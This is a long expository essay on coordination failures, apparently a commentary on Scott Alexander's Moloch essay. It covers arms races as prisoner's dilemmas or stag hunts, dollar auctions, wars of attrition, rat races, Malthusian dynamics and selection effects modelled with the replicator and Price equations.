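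His argument suggests that one of these worlds is closer to a prisoner's dilemma and another to a stag hunt, though he doesn't classify them this way himself. Where attack is easy, a state that arms alone can conquer others with little effort, so states have greed as well as fear as a reason to arm, and the rivalry looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Where attack is hard, a state that is content with its borders gains little by arming alone, so the main obstacle to cooperation is fear, as in a stag hunt. States have less to fear if they can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

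Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world because leaders had seen Prussia win quick wars and wrongly expected attackers to win again. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and if governments had understood this, they could have made their borders safe without alarming their neighbours.

His best example of states escaping the dilemma is the 1922 naval agreement between the United States and Japan. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. These terms made it harder for each country to attack the other. The agreement helped for some years but didn't survive Japan's expansion.

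Other scholars doubt that these conditions make as much difference as Jervis thinks. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing. Montgomery argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that when defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and a peaceful state still has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful.

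### Which game real arms races were

Archives seldom show whether a state preferred restraint on both sides to an advantage of its own. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concludes in favour of building. It leaves out the case where neither built, so we cannot tell which outcome the British would have preferred.

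There is some survey evidence about preferences during the Cold War. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) used answers from the US Senate and from people standing in for Soviet leaders, along with official statements from both countries, and concluded that the nuclear arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma". In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), he accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that this was no longer the best model. In his view, both sides now liked mutual reductions best and feared disarming alone most, but each believed that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

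This is a stag hunt in which each side thinks the other is playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each side arms out of fear, and the other takes its weapons as proof of greed. Plous proposed that one side break the cycle by disarming in a clear series of steps over a limited period, so that it could stop if the other didn't respond.

The evidence is suggestive, but politicians have good reason to say they prefer peace. Some of the evidence is also indirect, since the 1993 article relied partly on members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. Weapons purchases can't show which model fits, because both predict that both sides will arm.

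A single game may not describe all arms races. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, attribute them to several different patterns of preference, which two rivals need not share. They reject chicken as a model of a long arms race because it is too unstable, since a player who expects the other to keep defecting should give in. Chicken better fits a short crisis, when one side may have to back down within days.

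Arms races also don't always end in war. Downs and his co-authors cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight that didn't, including Argentina against Chile from 1890 to 1902 and Britain against the United States from 1916 to 1930. The list is a little generous, since it dates the end of the naval race between Britain and Germany to 1912, two years before they went to war. By the time Downs and his co-authors wrote, research on whether arms races make war more likely had produced conflicting results.

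If rivals can have different preferences, a state that would gladly disarm may be facing one that wants conquest. Jervis thinks Britain misjudged its rival in this way in the 1930s. Its leaders believed that Germany was frightened and could be satisfied with fair treatment. Their concessions might have reassured a frightened country, but they helped Hitler.

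## Contests for rank: dollar auctions, wars of attrition and rat races

Some of Alexander's examples are contests, in which people compete for a prize that only some of them can win. Fish farmers get cleaner water if they all run their filters, but people bidding for a dollar can't increase the prize by cooperating. They can only spend less competing for it. Under some rules, competitors spend as much as the prize is worth.

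### Paying more than a dollar for a dollar

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction that Shubik and his colleagues liked to run at parties. The highest bidder gets a dollar bill, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) follows two players, here called Anna and Ben, as they bid for a dollar. Anna has bid 20 cents and Ben 25. If she stops, she loses 20 cents, but if she bids 30 and he stops, she gains 70. Ben then reasons the same way. Later, Anna has bid 95 cents and Ben a dollar. She bids $1.05, more than the prize is worth, because stopping would cost her 95 cents and winning at that price would cost her only 5.

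Anna can't get her 95 cents back by stopping, so raising her bid costs her only another 10 cents. That makes sense if she thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to give up. The calculation is the same at 20 cents, $1 and $5. Shubik wrote that total payments of $3 to $5 were "not uncommon". He also recommended playing in a large crowd, when spirits were high and people were less inclined to calculate.

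He suspected that even careful players would pay more than a dollar on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that this doesn't happen in any equilibrium. In one equilibrium, somebody bids 5 cents and nobody challenges, because a challenger would expect an expensive fight. In others, two bidders may fight, and with 5-cent steps the bidder who is behind raises with 90% probability. Bids pass a dollar in about 14% of these fights, but many others end early.

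Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation in real auctions may be a coordination failure, since there are many equilibria and bidders don't know which one the others are playing. If bidders don't randomise, then in every equilibrium one always continues and the other always stops, according to *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012). As in the game of chicken, one bidder has to yield, and each prefers that the other does.

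Shubik's guests were probably making mistakes as well as failing to coordinate. In the fights that Ødegaard and Zheng describe, total payments reach $3 only about 5% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Shubik's experience.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that dollar auctions seldom happen and that one person explaining the rules is enough to stop them. An explanation could well work before the bidding starts, but it is less useful to Anna and Ben once both have bid, because whoever stops still loses money.

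### The war of attrition

Biologists study a similar contest, the war of attrition, in which two animals display at each other until one leaves. Both use up time and energy for as long as it lasts, and the one that holds out longer takes the prize. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how long natural selection would lead animals to hold out.

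In the stable solution, holding-out times vary at random, because no fixed time is stable. If every animal stayed for four minutes, one that stayed slightly longer would always win. But if the harm from staying exceeded half the prize's value, the average animal would be worse off for competing, and one that left immediately would do better.

Suppose the prize is worth v and time is measured by what each animal loses by waiting. Holding out a little longer, at a loss of dx, breaks even if the opponent has a probability of dx/v of leaving in that time, since the expected gain is then v × dx/v = dx. If the opponent were more likely to leave, the animal would gain by staying longer. A constant chance of leaving produces an exponential distribution with mean v, so the probability of holding out beyond a loss of x is e^(−x/v).

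The contest ends when the less persistent animal leaves, and the shorter of the two animals' persistence times averages v/2. Each side therefore spends half the prize's value on average, and together they spend all of it. For a $10 prize, each pays $5 on average and has an even chance of winning $10, so neither expects to gain anything. In about 14% of contests, both hold out past $10 and even the winner loses money. In *Game theory*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith said that two people in this position would simply toss a coin, which would be worth $5 on average to each.

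The prize in a contest is the difference between winning and losing, so animals that fight over food don't use all of it up in the fight. A bird that loses a territory can settle somewhere worse, so the contest uses up only the advantage of the better site.

Animals can settle a contest by following a convention, such as letting whichever arrived first keep the territory. Maynard Smith showed that this convention can be stable even if the first arrival is no stronger. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a range of unequal equilibria in the war of attrition, so rivals may behave very differently because of a difference that doesn't affect their payoffs.

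The evidence from animals is mixed. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied greatly in length and winners behaved much like losers until near the end, as he predicted. But real rivals are seldom equal. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Geoff Parker recalls that the male dung flies he watched usually differed in size, or one already had the female and the other was attacking. The theory is also hard to test. Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, point out that an observer sees only how long the loser held out, because the winner never reaches its limit.

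### More rivals, more waste

The more persistent side always wins a war of attrition, but in many other contests, such as lobbying or advertising, extra effort only improves the odds. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the standard model, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Someone who spends 30 out of a total of 100 has a 30% chance.

With n identical rivals and a prize of V, each spends V(n − 1)/n² in equilibrium. At that level, one more dollar of effort raises a contestant's expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For a prize of 100:

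| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Each contestant spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize. If everyone doubles or halves their effort, nobody's chances change. Two rivals who each spent 12.5 would still have even odds and would expect to gain 37.5 instead of 25. But either could then do better by raising their own spending to about 23.

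Luck reduces the waste. If a contestant's weight in the draw depends on the square root of effort, so that spending four times as much only doubles it, two rivals spend 12.5 each. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in contests fought over several battles also spend less in total than the prize is worth, although the upper limit on waste approaches the prize's full value as the minimum number of battles increases.

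Real contestants tend to spend more than the formula predicts on small prizes and less on large ones. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) suggests this happens because each extra dollar of winnings matters less to people as the prize grows, so a prize ten times as large isn't worth ten times as much effort.

### Goods that depend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, such as a top job or a house in the best part of town. Even if economic growth gives everyone a bigger house, they can't all have one that is bigger than average.

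Robert Frank, another economist, argues that this distorts what people buy. If a large house brings status and a long holiday doesn't, people will work more and take less holiday than they would if they could all agree to cut back. Each family that moves to a larger house makes its neighbours' houses seem smaller, and it has no reason to consider that harm.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about rank in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Respondents cared much less about rank in holiday time, which fits Frank's argument.

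Choosing between imaginary worlds has no real consequences, and people at one American university may not be typical. But a Dutch lottery that gives prizes to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode provides some evidence from behaviour. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people living next door to winners spent more on cars, although they hadn't won anything themselves.

People can also avoid some of these contests. Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) discusses how a worker may accept lower pay to be near the top of a less successful firm. Someone who cares about their chess rating may not mind that a neighbour has a new car. Competition for rank is harder to avoid when rank brings something everyone wants, such as a place at a good school.

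### The two-income trap

Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi made this argument about housing in *The Two-Income Trap* (2003). American mothers took jobs, and families used the extra income to outbid one another for houses in good school districts. Prices rose until two incomes bought what one used to buy. Families also became more vulnerable because they no longer had a parent at home who could start working if the other lost a job.

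Their main evidence compares a typical one-earner family of the early 1970s with a typical two-earner family about thirty years later. Inflation-adjusted income rose from $38,700 to $67,800. But after paying for taxes, the mortgage, childcare, cars and health insurance, the later family had around $17,000 left, slightly less than the earlier one.

The best objection comes from the same figures. The law professor Todd Zywicki pointed out that the family's annual mortgage payments rose by less than $4,000, while its taxes rose by about $13,000. Childcare also cost more than the increase in mortgage payments. Houses became larger over the period, and many women wanted careers for reasons unrelated to house prices.

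Sandra Black (1999) compared houses on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries near Boston and found that parents paid about 2.5% more for a house when the local school's test scores were 5% higher. This supports the idea that parents bid for good schools, but it doesn't suggest that the bidding used up most of a second income.

It is also harder to say what the bidding wastes. The extra money goes to whoever sells the house, and the second job produces something other people want, but the families lose time they would rather have spent at home. The prize isn't completely fixed either, since a town can build more houses or improve its weaker schools.

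### Long hours as a signal

In a rat race, people work too hard because their effort reveals something about them. George Akerlof described one in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (1976). Workers choose between assembly lines that run at different speeds, and everyone on a line is paid the average value of what its workers produce. Nobody can observe ability directly, but abler workers find a fast line easier to bear. Each worker therefore has a reason to choose a faster line than they would like, to share the pay of abler colleagues. The abler workers move to a still faster line to avoid sharing pay with less able ones.

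An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in a law firm. Suppose promotion is worth $50,000 a year, and the firm wants to promote only dedicated lawyers but can't tell who they are. For each extra hour they work per week, dedicated lawyers lose leisure they value at $3,000 a year, and other lawyers lose leisure they value at $5,000. If the firm promotes people who work ten extra hours a week, the others gain nothing by doing the same, because the lost leisure would cancel out the promotion. The dedicated lawyers get promoted but lose $30,000 worth of leisure, so they gain only $20,000 a year. If the firm could see who was dedicated, those lawyers could gain the full $50,000.

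Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor looked for this pattern at two large American law firms in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Partners in such firms share income, so they want new partners who will work hard, and they judge this by the hours that junior lawyers bill. Most of the junior lawyers would have preferred shorter hours to a pay rise, as the theory predicts. However, the study covers only two firms, and long hours have other possible causes. For example, a firm may prefer to have one lawyer who knows a whole case rather than two who each know half of it.

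*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates the share of the benefit from signalling that people use up in producing the signal. Suppose being thought 1% abler raises a person's reward by β%, and being 1% abler reduces the resources needed for any given signal by σ%. The share wasted is β/(β + σ), or half in the textbook case where both equal 1. Making exams harder doesn't change this share, because students settle for lower marks that take just as much effort. When people signal to win one of a limited number of prizes, more competitors increase the waste. In one simple case with N competitors, the share wasted is (N − 1)/N, the same as in the standard contest model.

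### How a contest differs from a prisoner's dilemma

A contest can look exactly like a prisoner's dilemma if the players have only two options. Suppose two rivals for a prize of 100 can each spend either 12.5 or 25. If both spend 12.5, each gets 37.5, and if both spend 25, each gets 25. If one spends 25 and the other 12.5, the higher spender gets 41.7 and the lower spender gets 20.8. These payoffs are in the prisoner's dilemma order, so spending 25 is the dominant strategy.

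That changes when the rivals can spend any amount. The best response to a rival who spends 25 is to spend 25 too, but it falls to 9 against a rival who spends 81, and to nothing against one who spends 100 or more. A contestant may therefore give up if a rival spends enough, whereas a fish farmer gains by switching off the filter whatever the neighbours do.

Contests also differ in what is lost. The fish farmers ruin the lake when they defect, but when contestants compete harder, somebody still wins the prize, so the loss is the effort itself. Contestants can therefore all cut back without anyone losing their place. If every family in a town cut its housing budget by the same proportion, the same families would get the best houses. Equal rivals under a common spending cap would also keep equal chances.

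A cap on effort can disturb the ranking when effort carries information. If the law firm allowed only five extra hours a week, the less dedicated lawyers would work them too, because they value the promotion at $50,000 and the lost leisure at only $25,000. The firm could then no longer distinguish them from the more dedicated lawyers.

### When the effort is useful

The effort spent in these contests isn't all wasted, because it can benefit whoever runs them. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted people's film ratings at least 10% better than its own. Entrants could see one another's scores and keep improving their programs. Ødegaard and Zheng compare this contest, the Netflix Prize, to a dollar auction, and write that the sponsor of such a competition benefits from everybody's work, including the losers'. In the dollar auction itself, the auctioneer gains the money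 that the players lose.

Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value to society, such as fights over monopoly rights, from useful ones, such as research. He thinks a government concerned with public welfare would stop many of the wasteful contests and might subsidise many of the useful ones. In the contest between ten rivals, if each dollar of effort gave other people 50 cents of benefit, the net loss would fall from 90 to 45. If it gave them $2, the contest would produce a net gain of 90.

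Signalling can also be useful because it sorts people. Frankel and Kartik measure only the signaller's private loss, and note that education also builds skills. In their model of a labour market, employers invest more efficiently when they know how able each worker is. The gain from better investment can outweigh the loss from signalling if workers differ enough in ability, or if more able workers lose much less by signalling.

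But a contest can produce useful work and still draw too much effort. A law firm's clients benefit from the extra hours its lawyers work, yet a lawyer who stays late to look dedicated may value the lost evening more than the client values the work. Research races can also duplicate effort. If ten teams find the same result within a month of one another, nine of them have added little except experience, although each had good reason to enter.

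## Malthusian dynamics: population growth and subsistence

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that producing more food wouldn't make people better off for long, because more of their children would survive and the larger population would eat the extra food. Economists call this pattern Malthusian dynamics. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma or a contest for rank, it can keep nearly everyone poor even if nobody is competing.

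### Poverty without rivals

In the simplest model, income per head, y, falls as the population, N, grows, because the same land has to support more people:

y = A × N^(−α)

A stands for technology and the quality of the land, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly crowding lowers income. The population grows when income is above the level y*, at which births equal deaths, and shrinks when income is below it. It stops changing only when y = y*, so it settles at

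N = (A/y*)^(1/α).

Suppose α is 0.5, and 10,000 people each have an income of 10, which is also y*. A new plough doubles the technology level A, so income rises to 20 and the population starts to grow. At 20,000 people, income has fallen to about 14, and at 40,000, four times the original population, it is back to 10.

Only something that affects births or deaths can change income in the long run. A disease that returns every generation raises y*, because people have to be better off to have enough surviving children to replace the dead. *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark's conclusion that war, disorder and bad sanitation "were the friends of mankind before 1800". A custom of marrying late also raises y*, so subsistence in this sense can be well above starvation.

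In the version of the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), each adult decides only how much income to spend on children and how much to keep, without trying to get ahead of a neighbour. Suppose adults spend a quarter of their income on children, and raising a child costs 5. At an income of 20, each adult raises one child and the population is stable. At 40, each raises two and the population grows.

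Population growth leads to poverty whether or not families share land. If every family had its own sealed valley, those that raised more than two children would still divide their valley among more and more heirs until the heirs were poor. On shared land, each extra child also leaves a little less for everyone else, much as each fish farm's waste dirtied the whole lake. This makes the problem harder to solve, because most of the benefit of having fewer children goes to other families, whereas a family alone in a valley gets all of it.

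### Hungry rats and missing artists

In Alexander's story, the first rats on the island live in luxury and have a dozen children each. If the colony started with one pair and grew sixfold each generation, it would pass 10,000 after five generations. By then there isn't enough food, some of each generation die, and a sect that gives up art appears.

The hunger and the loss of art have different causes. Suppose every rat is a devoted artist and no sect breaks away. The population still grows until the rats go hungry, but they keep making art. If art takes up a fifth of the time they could spend finding food, A is a fifth lower and, with α at 0.5, the island supports 6,400 rats instead of 10,000. Art reduces the population by 3,600, but each remaining rat eats as much as a rat on an island without art.

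Art disappears only if some rats give it up and leave more descendants than the artists, which is a selection effect. This could happen even while food was plentiful. But an extra hour of foraging saves more lives when food is scarce, so population growth increases the advantage of giving up art.

The island also has an overused commons. The rats eat nuts faster than the trees replace them, and a sect that holds back leaves more for the others. This overuse causes the cycle of boom and bust in Alexander's story. In the simple Malthusian model, the land never wears out and the population settles at a steady level.

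*The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models farmers who settle a new habitat, a case close to the rats' story but without the rival sects. The settlers have surplus food at first, sometimes for a long time. Then shortages quickly raise deaths and lower births, and hunger lasts indefinitely. More land and better harvests prolong the surplus period, while a larger founding group or higher fertility shortens it. The length of this period doesn't depend on how strongly hunger affects births and deaths, because nobody is hungry during it.

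### Denser but not richer

If Malthus was right, better land and technology should have made preindustrial countries more crowded but not richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this with estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In 1500, a country whose land was 1% more productive had 0.58% more people per square kilometre but only 0.04% more income per head, and the income difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

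They used the time since each country took up farming as a stand-in for its technology, because societies that farmed early had longer to develop writing, metalwork and cities. Among countries with data on both density and income, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% more density and 0.16% more income in 1500, though the income effect could again have been zero. Some third factor might have caused both early farming and dense populations, so they also looked at how many wild plants and animals that could be domesticated each region had in prehistory. These affected when farming began but probably had no other effect on population thousands of years later. When they took this into account, the link between early farming and density became stronger.

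The income results are weaker than the density results because they cover only 31 countries rather than 147. Even so, within the margin of error, the effect of land productivity on income is at most about 0.09%, far less than its effect on density. The effect of the history of farming on income could be more than 0.4%, so better technology may have made countries noticeably richer.

The income figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who had little direct evidence for most countries. If he had assumed that preindustrial people were all about equally poor, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor got similar results when they adjusted for this possibility. But later estimates show much more variation over time. Wu cites research finding that income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500.

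### Wages and births in England

England has better records than most countries. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) find that plagues strongly affected English wages between 1250 and 1870 by changing the size of the population. In the mid-fourteenth century, the Black Death killed at least a third of the population, leaving more land for each surviving worker, and wages eventually rose. They fell again as the population recovered, as the model predicts.

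Births also responded to wages. *Malthus in the Bedroom* shows that English couples had children closer together when real wages were higher, and that merchants and gentry had shorter gaps between births than poorer families did.

But according to Bouscasse and colleagues, these effects were weak enough for wages to stay away from their long-run level for long periods. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a population grows by 1% a year when income is double y*, and more slowly as income approaches y*. After the new plough doubles income from 10 to 20, income takes about 96 years to fall to 14 and another 96 to fall to 12.

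If technology keeps improving, income never falls all the way back to y*. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity didn't grow before 1600 and then grew by 2% per decade until 1800. In the example, growth at that rate would keep income nearly a third above y*. Income wouldn't rise further, because the population would grow just fast enough to offset each new improvement.

### The long run can be very long

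The historian Bret Devereaux objects to how people use Malthus's theory. When he writes that ordinary people lived better under Rome than under some other regimes, readers reply that institutions can't matter, because the population of a better society will soon grow until more people live in the same misery. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, he accepts that this follows from Malthus's premises but says the premises seldom hold.

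Devereaux's main point is that farming societies as a whole never had time to reach a stable limit. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, large parts of the American Great Plains were grazing land until the last 150 years, and world population kept growing. New techniques, trade, mills and draft animals created what he calls "headroom", and often a plague, an invasion or another invention came before people had used it up.

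The model predicts population growth whenever technology improves, so a growing world population isn't evidence against it. It requires only diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Malthus's assumption that food production grows in a straight line isn't necessary. But Devereaux is right about the timescale. In the plough example, people are still about 20% better off after two centuries, which is longer than many governments last.

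He also points out that some comforts have little effect on the number of births. A family that eats 3,000 calories a day in a house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct lives better than one that eats the same amount in a mud hut. In a model that measures only food, the two families would be equally well off.

### Bread and flowers

Wu, an economist at Peking University, builds a theory on the same distinction. In it, bread stands for goods that help people survive and raise children, and flowers stand for things people enjoy that do little to increase the population. Population growth keeps bread per person at the level where births equal deaths, but it doesn't limit flowers. If someone finds a way to grow twice as many flowers, everyone can permanently have twice as many.

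In Wu's model, better bread technology instead lowers living standards once the population has adjusted. Living standards are then proportional to (B/A)^β, where B is flower technology, A is bread technology and β is the share of spending that goes on flowers. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If A quadruples, the population grows sixteenfold. Each person then has as much bread as before but only a quarter as many flowers, so living standards halve. Quadrupling B instead would double living standards.

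Potatoes were bread in this sense, and by one estimate Wu cites, they account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. Tea, coffee and sugar were closer to flowers, and by the end of the eighteenth century they had improved English lives by the equivalent of at least 16% of income. Wu also found that English population growth before 1800 depended on how affordable barley and oats were, and hardly at all on how affordable wheat or meat was. Barley and oats, the food of the poor, made up only about 10% of the economy.

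Why, then, didn't luxuries make people better off long before the industrial revolution? World population grew about a thousandfold between the start of farming and the industrial revolution. With α at 0.5, that required bread technology to improve about thirtyfold, so flower technology must have improved by the same factor if living standards stayed the same.

Wu would expect flower technology to have improved faster than bread technology, because craftsmen can divide up their work and keep their methods secret more easily than farmers can. In a simulation where flower technology improved twice as fast as bread technology, living standards rose about tenfold over 10,000 years. Population growth alone therefore can't explain why people stayed poor. Wu rejects competition for rank as an explanation because people were short of goods, not just dissatisfied with what they had.

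Wu's answer is selection between groups. Places with plenty of flowers have higher living standards, so they attract people from places with plenty of bread, where births exceed deaths. The migrants bring their own skills and habits, which spreads bread technology and dilutes the flower culture. Invaders have a similar effect. When Wu let migrants carry technology between a hundred simulated regions, the upward trend in living standards disappeared, even when only about 0.1% of people a year would move to a neighbouring region twice as rich. If people adopted only technologies better than their own, living standards rose for a while and then levelled off.

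Wu's criticism of Malthus is more convincing than the proposed solution. If some comforts don't lead to more births, Malthus's theory doesn't explain why people failed to accumulate them. But the simulations show only that migration could have prevented this accumulation, not that it did. Wu's best evidence about migration is that in northern European cities between 1600 and 1650, deaths exceeded births by 0.33% a year, yet the population grew by 0.32% a year because people kept moving in. This shows that people moved to places with more luxuries, but many of them presumably learned city trades after they arrived.

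Living standards may also have varied more than the theory assumes. One estimate puts income in Roman Italy in 150 AD at about three times the usual level for ancient societies. Another paper Wu co-wrote explores the possibility that the long stagnation never happened.

Some of Wu's historical cases also involve incentives. In the fourth century BC, Shang Yang, a minister of the Chinese kingdom of Qin, punished commerce and restricted entertainment so that more resources would go to farming. These reforms were an incentive effect if Qin made them because it feared its neighbours, but Qin's later conquest of its six rivals was selection.

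### Why farming spread

Early farmers seem to have had less leisure, a less varied diet and more frequent famines than the foragers before them. Alexander's explanation is that every tribe had to farm or die. But this leaves out population growth, which could have made farmers poor even without other tribes.

The first people to farm may well have eaten better than foragers until their numbers grew. Suppose farming multiplied A by ten. With α at 0.5, the land would eventually support a hundred times as many people, each with no more food than a forager had. By then they couldn't return to foraging, because it would give each of them only a tenth of the food they needed.

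Wu describes farming as a prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't quite fit if the first farmers gained and only their descendants, perhaps centuries later, were worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players who defect are the ones who suffer.

Competition between groups mattered once some people farmed and others didn't, because a tribe that chose to keep foraging would have had neighbours who were far more numerous and short of land. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) models two groups of hunter-gatherers in which the larger group can occupy more land. If land is proportional to numbers, both groups have the same amount per person, and a group that has more children with that much land eventually replaces the other. If a growing group gains land more slowly than it gains people, the smaller group keeps more land per person and both survive.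 This may help explain why foragers lasted longest in deserts and the Arctic, where farmers had little use for the land.

In Europe, farming spread together with the genes of early farmers, which Wu takes as evidence that foragers didn't simply copy their neighbours. Ancient DNA supports this. Most early farmers in central Europe were descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. But the first farmers in central Anatolia seem to have been descended mostly from local foragers. So farming probably began when foragers changed how they lived, and then spread across much of Europe because farmers' descendants replaced or absorbed the foragers there.

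### How falling fertility broke the pattern

Malthus wrote just as the pattern he described was beginning to break down. According to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, the historian Tony Wrigley noted that population growth above 1% a year would have brought hunger and falling wages in any earlier period. During the industrial revolution, wages roughly kept pace.

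One reason is that productivity was growing faster. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it grew by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. With α at 0.5, that is almost enough to keep income steady while the population grows by 1% a year. They also find that land was becoming less important to production. Factories need little land, so in the model α falls and population growth reduces income less.

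If population growth had continued to rise with income, it could eventually have caught up with these gains. Instead, countries went through the demographic transition, in which death rates fell first, so the population grew quickly, and then birth rates fell too. Devereaux notes that this has happened in nearly all societies as they have grown richer and better educated, and that world population is likely to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion.

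One possible reason for smaller families is that children take time. If a child costs a fixed amount of food and clothing, parents whose income doubles can afford twice as many. But if a child takes up a fixed share of their working time, doubling their wages also doubles the income they give up for each child. In Ashraf and Galor's model, parents would have the same number of children as before. Longer schooling makes each child more expensive still, and parents who expect all their children to survive don't need extra ones. Contraception has also made it much easier for parents to have only as many children as they want.

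Once births stop rising with income, better technology can make people permanently richer. By Wu's count, world output has grown about 150-fold since the industrial revolution, while population has grown only sixfold.

The old pattern could still return. Minds that can be copied, for example, might multiply without taking up anyone's time. Among humans, some groups still have large families, and if their children do the same, these groups will make up a growing share of the population. Average family size would then rise again without any family changing its mind about how many children to have.

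## Selection pressure: change without anyone choosing it

A selection effect, such as the spread of large families, needs only the three things listed in *Towards a universal theory of competition and selection* (Fog, 2009): variation, selection and inheritance.

For selection to change how much art the rats make on Alexander's island, some rats must spend more time on art than others, art must affect how many descendants a rat leaves, and pups must take after their parents in how much time they spend on it. Without inheritance, artists could starve in every generation and the next one would still contain just as many of them.

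### How fast a costly trait disappears

Biologists describe the process with the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is the share of the population that is of a given type, f is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The left side is the rate at which x changes. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below.

Suppose making art reduces a rat's fitness by 2%. In a population of artists and non-artists, the artists' share, x, then falls by 0.02 × x(1 − x) per generation. That is only about 0.02 percentage points when 99% of rats are artists, because there are few non-artists to multiply, and half a percentage point when half are. The share takes about 120 generations to fall from 99% to 90%, another 220 to reach 10%, and another 120 to reach 1%. The total is about 460 generations, or 11,500 years at a human generation time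 of 25 years.

### Separating selection from changed behaviour

A second equation helps with a question from Alexander's garment industry, where average pay could fall because owners cut it or because generous owners went bankrupt. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate the two. As Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020), the change in the average of any characteristic z is

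Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

In the garment industry, z is a firm's hourly pay, and w is its relative growth, which is its final share of all workers divided by its initial share. The first term, the covariance, measures selection and is negative if firms with higher pay tend to shrink. In the second term, Δz is the change in a firm's own pay, and E is the average across firms. This term gives more weight to changes at growing firms.

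Suppose half of a town's garment workers earn $20 an hour at generous firms and half earn $16 at other firms, for an average of $18. Ten years later, the generous firms employ 30% of the workers and have cut their pay to $19, so the average is $16.90. If no firm had changed its pay, the average would have been $17.20. Selection therefore accounts for 80 cents of the fall, and the pay cuts account for the other 30 cents.

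This equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what wages will do next. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this would be useful to a child just learning the game. The equation defines selection precisely and puts everything else, including incentive effects and plain mistakes, in the second term.

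The result also depends on what an economist chooses to follow. If a firm cuts its pay to match a rival's, an economist following firms will record a change in behaviour, while one following pay policies could treat the new policy as the offspring of the rival's and record selection instead. Both are legitimate, since the equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out. This may be why Alexander's two summaries are so easy to confuse. A pay policy can spread either because firms copy it or because firms without it go bankrupt, and the difference matters a great deal to the firms even though the policy spreads either way.

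### The same decline with opposite results

A trait can disappear in the same way whether or not its loss leaves the population worse off. In the art example, making art lowers a rat's fitness by 2% regardless of what other rats do, so average fitness rises by about 2% as art disappears. This is not a collective action failure, because no rat would leave more descendants if all the others kept making art. A rat that thinks art is worth having fewer descendants can make it without the others' cooperation. Anyone who wanted the island to have art would still regret the result.

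Now suppose the trait is grooming, and that a rat that picks parasites off a companion loses 2% of its fitness but adds 6% to the companion's. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* sets up the game in the same way, with a cooperator accepting a loss to give the other player a larger benefit. In units of 2%, two groomers each gain 2, and two rats that don't groom get nothing. If only one grooms, it loses 1 and the other gains 3.

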